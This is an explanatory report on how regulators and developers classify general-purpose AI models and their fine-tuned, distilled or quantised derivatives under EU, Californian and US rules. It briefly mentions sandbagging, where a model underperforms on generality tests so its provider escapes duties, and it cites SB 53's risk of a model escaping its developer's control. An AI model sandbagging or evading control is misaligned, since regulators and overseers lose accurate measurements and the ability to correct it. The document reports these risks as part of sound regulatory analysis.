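# How to classify general-purpose AI models and their fine-tuned derivatives under capability thresholds

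## What is being classified when a regulator classifies an AI model?

Classifying an AI model means deciding which legal duties, or which parts of a company's own safety policy, apply to it. Most such rules concern general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and other firms can build them into many applications. A typical rule sets a threshold, either an amount of training computation or a level of ability, and attaches heavier duties to models above it. In the European Union, those duties include testing the model for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to evaluate models, restrict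 access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

All of this assumes that people can tell what "the model" is. Developers usually follow a model with smaller copies, updates and special editions, and other firms train existing models further. A model made by altering another model's weights, or by training on its outputs, is a *derivative*, and the model it came from is its *base model*.

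### How developers make and alter a model

A language model is a neural network. For present purposes, it consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and *weights* (or parameters), which are a very long list of numbers used in those operations. The model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

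*Pre-training* gives the weights their values. A program feeds the network trillions of tokens, compares its guess at each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. Most of the network's broad abilities come from this stage. The saved result, a *checkpoint*, can continue text but is an unreliable assistant, so the developer then begins post-training. This consists largely of *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model, usually on less data than pre-training, such as instructions paired with good answers. Much of this work uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the network produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

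The switch from pre-training to fine-tuning does not mark a clear point where one model ends and another begins. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that both stages use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. These are differences of degree, so if a firm trains a finished model on another trillion tokens of medical text, that training could be called either pre-training or fine-tuning.

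Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights untouched. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the trainer freezes the base model and trains a small file of extra numbers, called an adapter, which modifies the base's calculations when someone loads the two together. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for a clear definition and ended up proposing their own, in which a model is the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. Under that definition the adapter is part of the model, since somebody trained it and it does nothing by itself. But a hosting company can run one frozen base with two hundred customers' adapters, and a definition of what goes into a model doesn't by itself determine whether the company is running one model or two hundred.

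Other techniques weaken the link between a model's ancestry, its weights and its behaviour. *Distillation* trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can be a hundred times smaller than the teacher and share none of its weights, yet still acquire much of its capability. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, so the result has more than one parent. *Quantisation* stores each weight at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This can change nearly every number in the file while making the model's behaviour only slightly worse.

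Requiring identical weights is too strict a test of whether two models are the same, because a quantised copy would fail it. Common descent is too loose a test, because it would count two models as the same even if one firm had fine-tuned the base model to excel at weapons chemistry and another had trained it to forget the subject.

An operator may surround a model with other software, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that precede whatever the user types), a database of documents for the software to fetch, filters that block certain requests or answers, and tools such as a web browser. Sun and colleagues use the term *AI system* for the whole assembly and put the system prompt and the database outside the model. A trained filter has parameters of its own, and they count it as part of the model "in some cases". Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise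 Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, likewise treat better prompting, tool use and different ways of sampling answers as changes to the system, though they grant that these changes may improve performance on some tasks. The same weights can therefore score differently on the same test, depending on the software around them.

Nobody involved claims to have found a natural line between one AI model and another. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that distillation, quantisation and merging make it difficult to delineate a model clearly. Pacchiardi and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, go further and deny that there is any objective and meaningful choice of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They cite the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether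 a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and ask the same about a model whose "parts" have all been modified but which behaves exactly as before. It's hard to see what fact about the weights could prove them wrong. Rule-makers draw the line for a purpose, and their purposes differ.

### Three decisions

One decision, about *class*, is whether a model is general-purpose and, if so, whether it belongs among the models subject to the heaviest duties. An official can decide this for a single model without comparing it with any other version.

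*Identity* is the question of whether two versions are the same model. If they are, the developer can usually keep its documents and test results and update them. Otherwise, it may have to start again.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, splits the question of identity further. Identity over time concerns whether a system is still the same one after an update. His example is a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints, and the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The provider insists that it is the same system because its accuracy has held steady, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. Identity at one time concerns whether two versions that exist side by side are the same system. For example,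 one vendor offers two biometric border-control systems to two airports. Both use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but they run at different speeds and have very different licence fees.

Ferrario would settle both cases by checking what the system is for, which standards of good functioning its documentation commits it to, and how well it meets them. That looks workable for a triage program, which has one job, but it works poorly for general-purpose models. As Pacchiardi and colleagues observe, these models have no "intended purpose" in the EU's sense, so an auditor has no comparable fixed reference.

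A regulator could also assess a training recipe or a plan for future changes instead of a finished set of weights. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs (2026)* considers high-risk AI systems that contain a fine-tuned model, for which EU law will require the provider to declare an expected level of accuracy. When the provider retrains such a system, the old checkpoint doesn't describe the new version, so the paper treats the declared accuracy as a property of the training recipe. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for future changes together with a medical device, and a retraining that follows the plan and meets its acceptance criteria needs no new marketing submission. Again, these products have a fairly definite job, and commitments about a recipe for a general-purpose model would have to cover far more.

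*Responsibility* falls on people and firms. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that their own components had elicited the behaviour. Under the EU AI Act, the main duties fall on the *provider*, the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A *downstream modifier* (an outside party that alters the model and is not acting for the provider) takes on that role only if its changes are large enough. The Commission's rough test is whether the changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

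*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses other triggers legislators could choose, including the amount of fine-tuning, the kind of data, the gain in capability and the manner of release. The amount of fine-tuning is relatively easy to measure but is a poor proxy for risk on its own. A rule based on the data, such as one covering any fine-tuning on material about chemical or biological weapons, targets risk better but misses modifications that involve no fine-tuning. A rule based on the manner of release could push firms towards the kinds of release it doesn't cover.

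Whether a modified model is new, who is responsible for it, and which class it belongs to are separate decisions that are easy to confuse. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines infers that because not every modification creates a new model, those who modify a model do not automatically take on all of a provider's duties. This is fine as a description of the Commission's policy, but the inference doesn't hold, because whether a model is new doesn't determine who is responsible for it. The original developer can release a new model and remain the responsible party, and a law could make a hospital's supplier answer for its own changes to something everyone agrees is still the old model. Class can also vary independently of the other two, since fine-tuning may leave a model too narrow to be general-purpose, whoever did it.

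### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A *compute threshold* determines which duties apply to a model by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to the most heavily regulated class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The threshold is based on *scaling laws*, the observation that models improve predictably as developers increase compute, data and parameters. Developers must also plan their compute before training starts, so they can estimate in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. The Commission nevertheless calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. One reason, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, is that a developer that uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual to answer questions usually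 needs only about a hundredth of the training compute.

For a dense model, i.e. one that uses all its weights on every token, a simple approximation gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to run a token through the network, and about four more to work out how each weight should change. The Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Providers may use other methods if they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%.

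Classification also depends on which compute is counted. When a provider works out whether its model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission wants it to include the compute used to generate any non-public synthetic training data, including samples that were later discarded. The provider may leave out the compute used to test the model and, in a distillation, to train the teacher model.

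A *capability threshold* bases duties on what the model can do, such as complete a cyberattack without human help. This is closer to what people are worried about, and it can catch a small model with dangerous skills. But it requires testing, and the results depend on the prompts, tools and effort that testers put in. As *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* notes, nobody can assess the gain from a modification until someone has made it. The level may also change over time. The Commission expects this in the EU, where the law ultimately defines the top class by capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", with the 10^25 figure as a presumption.

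Drafters have also used compute to separate versions of a model. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a "covered" model that someone fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, as a covered model in its own right. A covered model fine-tuned with less compute would have been a "covered model derivative", a category that also included copies combined with other software and even unmodified copies.

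### One developer and six derivatives

A hypothetical case shows how the decisions come up together. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and post-training adds 1.2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.32 × 10^26. The developer then makes three derivatives, and three outside parties obtain the weights and make one each.

| Derivative | Who makes it | What they do | Compute for this step (FLOP) |
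|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | The developer | Stores the weights at lower precision | Next to none |
| Vetted-user version | The developer | Reduces the safeguards for approved customers | Little or none |
| Student | The developer | Distils the model into one with 8 billion parameters, on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Hospital version | A hospital supplier | Fine-tunes on 10^9 tokens | 6 × 10^21 |
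| Firm A's version | Firm A | Reinforcement learning | 5 × 10^25 |
| Firm B's version | Firm B | Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 |

Two of these entries need qualification. The developer can make the vetted-user version by switching off a filter, which leaves the weights unchanged, or by training the model to refuse less, which changes them, and a customer may be unable to tell which the developer did. The student's 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP covers only its own training. If the teacher also had to process all 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, at about two operations per weight for each token, that would take another 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about forty times the student's figure.

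The number of models depends on what the regulator counts. There are seven distinct sets of weights, or eight including the checkpoint from before post-training. Either total drops by one if the vetted-user version differs only in lacking a filter. There are two architectures, the original's and the student's, and four firms that have made something. To count by behaviour, an official would have to test every version and then decide how large a difference makes two versions separate models.

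## How is a general-purpose model told apart from a narrow one?

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do and sets no numerical threshold. The EU's duties for general-purpose models don't apply to a narrow model, however much compute went into it.

### The definition in Article 3(63)

The definition mainly requires that a model display "significant generality" and be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs printed before the articles, treats these as the key functional characteristics (*Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, ai-act-law.eu). *General-purpose AI models*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a contrasting example of a narrow model that identifies faulty components on a production line.

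The definition also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", such as next-token prediction during pre-training. The word "including" before this phrase makes such training a typical example, not a requirement. The definition applies however the provider places the model on the market, whether as a download or as a paid online service.

Others must also be able to integrate a general-purpose model into a variety of downstream systems. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that a provider might avoid the classification by failing this requirement alone, perhaps by cryptographically locking a capable model to one device. Finally, the definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping, until the developer places them on the market.

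None of this tells a firm how wide a range of tasks is wide enough, or how well the model must do them.

### The Commission's test

The European Commission's guidelines use an indicative test for general-purpose models with two conditions: the model's training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Language here means text, including computer code, or audio, including speech. The Commission chose this test after deciding that it could not list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do.

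The compute figure is based on recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as general. Compute combines model size and data in one number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion parameters after about 1.7 trillion.

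The Commission raised the threshold from 10^22 FLOP in its consultation paper to 10^23 in the final guidelines, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explained that its example models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it didn't consider such models representative of what the Act should cover. This is a reason about whom to regulate, and it doesn't show that models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP lack generality. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, the news site The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold and another 126 that might be.

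The test needs the condition on outputs because a compute threshold alone would also include a large weather model. The Commission argues that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. It concedes that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many different kinds of visual content.

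In the worked example, the eight-billion-parameter student easily passes the test for a general-purpose model, since its own training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and it generates text. If the developer had used 2 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the student's own training would have taken 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the test would have indicated that it was not general-purpose. The model might still have been able to answer questions on most subjects.

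The test isn't binding. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the test is "not an absolute rule" and that each case needs its own assessment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still listed 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026.

### Exceptions and hard cases

In exceptional cases, whether a model counts as general-purpose depends on whether it has the required generality, even if the test gives the opposite result. Most of the Commission's examples of such cases are models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

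| What the developer trained the model to do | Result of the compute-and-output test | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a broad range of text | General-purpose | Likely general-purpose |
| Transcribe speech | General-purpose, since it generates text | Narrow |
| Read text aloud | General-purpose, since it generates speech | Narrow |
| Sharpen or repair images | General-purpose, since it generates images | Narrow |
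| Make music from text prompts that include lyrics | General-purpose, since sung lyrics count as speech | Narrow |
| Make sound effects, with poor-quality speech | General-purpose, since it generates speech | Narrow |
| Play chess or video games | Not general-purpose | Narrow |
| Model weather or physical systems | Not general-purpose | Narrow |

The kind of output is enough to classify the chess and weather models as narrow, and their narrow set of tasks confirms it. The test gives the wrong answer for the transcription and music models, so the Commission overrides it by looking at what they can do. The image row contains an error. The test covers *text-to-image* generation, and a program that sharpens photographs need not accept text, so it should fail the test. The Commission instead says it passes and then exempts it.

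Each example that classifies a model at 10^24 FLOP as narrow also does so on the condition that the model can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The examples therefore assume the fact that a provider would most need help to establish. None of them shows the opposite exception, a model below 10^23 FLOP that is still general.

The comparison between image and music models is harder to defend. A text-to-image model may count as general because it can make logos, diagrams and fake photographs. A music model can make jingles, film scores and lullabies, but the Commission's example treats these as one narrow set of tasks. Burden and colleagues point out in a footnote that what counts as a "task" is tied to what "wide range" means. If "making an image" were a single task, most image generators would be narrow too. The Commission's division may well be sensible policy, since realistic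 images have more uses in other firms' products, but that is a judgement about uses that the definition doesn't provide.

### A general model trained for one job

Suppose the hospital supplier in the worked example sells its version purely as a tool for writing discharge letters. The supplier's fine-tuning added only about 0.005% to the base model's training compute, so the model can probably still do many things it isn't advertised for, such as translating Portuguese and writing software, though perhaps a little worse than before.

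Article 3(63) classifies a model by what it can do, and relabelling a model doesn't change its abilities, so the better reading is that this version keeps its generality. For AI *systems*, by contrast, high-risk status can depend on intended purpose. Mayer Brown explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation help determine that purpose. A careful description can therefore keep a system out of the high-risk class.

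The Commission's examples concern models trained "specifically" for one job and don't cover this case. A footnote in the guidelines says that "fine-tuning for specialisation" may follow the large pre-training run, which suggests that specialisation is an ordinary stage in developing a general-purpose model. Recital 97 also allows for models being fine-tuned "into new models", and nothing in the Act requires the new model to be general because its base was.

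Whether the model remains general-purpose depends on how the supplier specialises it. If the supplier only adds a system prompt and a filter that blocks non-medical questions, the weights and the model's generality stay the same. If the supplier replaces the last layer of the network so that it can return only "urgent" or "not urgent", the altered model can no longer write anything. Burden and colleagues' procedure would exclude it at the first step, which rules out models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. Heavy fine-tuning that damages the model's other skills is an intermediate case, and the regulator would have to test whether the model still does other things competently.

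The triage version is also hard to classify because most of what the network learned in pre-training may still be in its remaining layers, and an engineer with the model file could try attaching a text output again. The EU definition does not address what a model could be turned into with little work.

### Measuring generality directly

Burden and colleagues propose to test for generality instead of inferring it from compute. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre as outside experts, so it isn't the Commission's position, and they set no official cut-off. They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities, drawn from psychological theories of human intelligence and adapted for AI, and pick four domains as the most relevant:

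- attention and search, which is finding the relevant items in a mass of information;
- comprehension and expression, which is understanding ideas and putting them into words or another medium;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which is generalising from examples and instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They leave out abilities such as handling physical objects because a model can be general-purpose without them. They acknowledge that a different selection might be defensible.

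The measurement uses a method called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe). A language model rated more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, using written rubrics to score how much of each ability a question demands. For instance, finding one clause in a long contract would rate high on search and low on arithmetic. Human reviewers checked the ratings.

To score a model on one ability, the tester measures its success rate at each level of demand for that ability, leaving out questions that demand more of some other ability so that a hard sum doesn't lower the score for reading. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. According to the study, a plain average of benchmark results isn't adequate because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. There is some evidence that the scores measure something real, since predictors built on the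 demand ratings routinely reach an AUROC of 0.85 or more when predicting which new questions a model will get right (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Burden and colleagues also propose tying the levels to people, so that a level 3 question is one that about one person in a thousand can answer. Checking level 5 directly would take something like 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. The scores they report aren't yet tied to people in this way.

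A regulator then has to combine the domain scores into a single verdict, for example by averaging them or by requiring a pass in three of the four domains. The kind of average matters if a model's scores are uneven. A model that scored 5, 5, 5 and 1 would have an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5, so a single weak score lowers the harmonic mean most. For the real models in the study, which have fairly even profiles, the choice of average usually changes the score by less than 0.1 and matters much less than the cut-off.

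| Model | Arithmetic mean | General-purpose at 3.0? | General-purpose at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.85 | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
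| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | No | No |

Of the 15 models in the study, eight pass at a threshold of 3.0, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. The study favours 4.0 as the level that matches intuition and gives GPT-4o as an example of a model it would include, but GPT-4o's reported average is just below 4.0.

These results show that a higher-scoring model is better, but not necessarily more general. GPT-3.5 Turbo falls below even a cut-off of 3.0, though it ran the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, when people used it for essays, recipes and code. The largest Llama model falls below 4.0, though with 405 billion parameters it would cross the Commission's 10^23 FLOP line after only about 41 billion training tokens. A cut-off from 3 to 4 is also hard to reconcile with recital 98, which treats a billion parameters and a large amount of data as enough. Averaging ability levels mixes how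 well a model does with how many kinds of thing it can do, so a chatbot that is mediocre across many tasks looks narrow.

The larger gap is that all 15 models are language models, so the study never tests whether the method can tell a narrow model, such as a transcriber or a chess program, from a general-purpose one. The results also can't be used to check the compute threshold. The study's plot of ability against compute has an axis labelled from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, but at 10^22 FLOP the 405-billion-parameter model would have seen only about four billion tokens, which is far too few.

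Direct testing would generally have practical problems too. A provider that wants to avoid duties has a reason to make its model underperform, which Burden and colleagues call sandbagging. Scores also depend on the tools a model can use. Burden and colleagues want evaluators to control access to the tests, decide in advance which tools are allowed, and revise any cut-off periodically. The method looks more useful for disputed cases, such as the hospital version, than as a replacement for a number that a firm can calculate before training.

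### Two American definitions

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the term "foundation model". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines this as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The definition lists no kinds of output, and the law uses a compute threshold only to identify which foundation models are "frontier" models. The word "designed" makes the developer's aim relevant, which it isn't under the EU definition. The hospital supplier could argue that it designed its version only for discharge letters, though the version would remain adaptable to much more.

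President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" by both its generality and its danger. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be usable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to be a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model that met these conditions was covered even if it had safeguards against misuse. The clause on easy modification fills the gap in the EU text, at least for dangerous abilities, but the order did not say how easy the modification had to be. The size condition would have excluded the eight-billion-parameter student, regardless of its capabilities.

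The order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting models to the government. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Such a model is probably narrow under the EU definition, for much the same reason as a weather model. The EU uses 10^23 FLOP to help identify models with many uses, whereas the US order used the same number to identify models whose few uses might be unusually dangerous. A regulator that looks only for generality will miss these narrow but potentially dangerous models.

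President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, instead directs agencies to use classified benchmarks of cyber capability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers can then volunteer those models for government review before release. The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to define the term. Depending on their definition, a specialised hacking model could qualify without being general-purpose in the EU's sense.

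## Which general-purpose models go into the highest-risk class?

A general-purpose model belongs to the EU's top class (a *systemic-risk model* for short) if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also put a model in the class by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

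This definition is relative, so whether a model meets it depends on what other developers have built, and the answer changes as they build more. A provider planning next year's model can't know what level of capability will qualify, so the Act also sets a numerical threshold that the provider can check for itself.

### The presumption and how to rebut it

The presumption in Article 51(2) applies once a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must keep monitoring its compute, because later training may bring the total above the threshold.

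The developer in the worked example plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training, twelve times the threshold. It should therefore notify the Commission before the model exists, giving its estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it calculated it.

With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The simplest argument is that the model is weaker than would be expected from its compute, for instance because the training data were poor. The provider can support this with benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecast results. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the data, the expected tools and anything else relevant to capability. The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will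 consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

All the duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

The compute threshold is fixed, but the capabilities needed to meet the definition rise as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the largest in the world in 2023. In late 2026 it's unlikely to match the most advanced models, so its provider would have a good argument under Article 3(64) for removing it from the class. But the Act treats successful rebuttals as exceptional. If most models just above the threshold deserve to leave the class, the presumption that they belong there is no longer reliable.

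Providers argue against classification "with" the notification, when the model may well be near the frontier. If the Commission *designated* the model, Article 52 lets the provider ask for a reassessment later. The article has no equivalent for models that entered the class through their compute, even if better models have since overtaken them.

### Safeguards don't take a model out of the class

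In the European Commission's view, a model that is among the most capable poses systemic risks even if its provider has safeguards or plans to add them, such as filters that block dangerous requests or access limited to approved customers. The Commission treats these safeguards as part of how the provider must manage those risks.

This seems right, because the duties attached to the class include continuing to assess and reduce the risks. If good safeguards ended that duty, nobody would be obliged to check that they kept working. Safeguards can also be easy to undo. In the worked example, the developer may only need to switch off a filter to make the vetted-user version.

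Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners, partly to limit criminal use and partly to give defenders time to prepare. It treats this staged access as a way of reducing systemic risk under the Act. On the Commission's reading, the restriction could help Anthropic meet its duties but couldn't exempt Mythos from them.

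It's less clear what a provider could argue for a highly capable model. Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics", which suggests that some very capable models might present no systemic risk. The Commission allows for such arguments but gives no example of one that would succeed.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. In its guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use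 can be decisive.

The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can request a reassessment six months after the decision, but only for reasons that have arisen since. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. In that case the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

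The number of users is an awkward basis for classification under this scheme. A mediocre model with a hundred million users could spread the same error widely, and recital 111 mentions "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as a ground for classification. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose a trigger based on reach, with reporting thresholds for providers and specified measures of use. Yet Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A designation based on popularity alone would invite the objection that a widely used but unremarkable model has no such capabilities. The Commission would reply that Article 51 allows it to act on either equivalent capabilities or an equivalent "impact".

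### California's higher threshold

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. The statute, as published by AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, an export-control rule that the next administration abandoned a few months later, used the same figure.

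California makes 10^26 FLOP part of the definition of a frontier model, so there is no presumption for a developer to rebut. A foundation model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model even if it performs poorly. The state can't designate a model below the threshold, even if it has dangerous abilities. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and might require another law.

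SB 53 then leaves developers to assess capabilities. Those above a revenue threshold must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and they may use several tiers. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

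### Company policies classify each ability separately

The largest developers adopted frameworks like this before any law required it. They generally rate a model in several domains, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and set safeguards for each rating.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", the level below, as a precaution. A company may therefore assign a rating because it can't rule out a capability, much as the EU presumes that a model has certain capabilities based on its training compute.

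Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, the lower one, and CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

One model can therefore belong to several classes at once. The base model in the worked example took 1.32 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so it's presumptively a systemic-risk model in the EU and a frontier model in California. Its developer might also rate it at the top level for cyber and a lower level for biology. These classifications don't conflict, because they serve different purposes. The EU class determines whether the provider must assess systemic risks, while the company's cyber rating determines, for example, who may use the model to look for software vulnerabilities.

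Classifying a model by domain is more informative than giving it a single class, since it lets developers apply the strictest safeguards to the abilities that need them. Its weakness is that the developer writes the thresholds, runs the tests and can later revise both. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify material changes to its framework within 30 days, but the state doesn't set the thresholds.

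### How many models will cross the lines?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how quickly the number of covered models will grow.

They first projected the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold growth, which counts for three-quarters, and the 6.3-fold growth in training compute seen from 2017 to 2023. They assumed developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total. Finally, they ran the simulation 1,000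 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, such as the share of compute that goes to the largest model.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are running totals, and the last counts only models released in that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP by year-end | Above 10^26 FLOP by year-end | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest model |
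|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

On the table's median figures, about 53 models at the end of 2026 would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below California's. The EU's threshold also appears to capture many models besides "the most advanced models". About 32 models would cross it during 2026, roughly twice as many as would come within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute. By 2028, about three times as many would.

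These forecasts are less certain than Kumar and Manning suggest. Their method's 90% intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, which they take as considerable evidence for the method. But they used data from those same years to set it up, and some of the intervals are very wide. The interval for the number of models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023 runs from 36 to 128. The method also gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, against 24 in Epoch AI's count, but they had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance.

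They acknowledge other limits. Their data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many less prominent ones, so the medians are probably too low. On the other hand, some of the models will never be on sale in the EU, and the Act may not treat every release as a separate model. The table therefore shows the trend more reliably than the number of models the Commission will have to handle.

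Kumar and Manning also consider replacing the fixed threshold with one that moves with the frontier. A regulator could announce every three months that the rules cover any new model within a factor of ten of the largest existing one. The number of new models covered would stay at around 15 a year, which would make staffing easier. The class would also be closer to the Act's definition.

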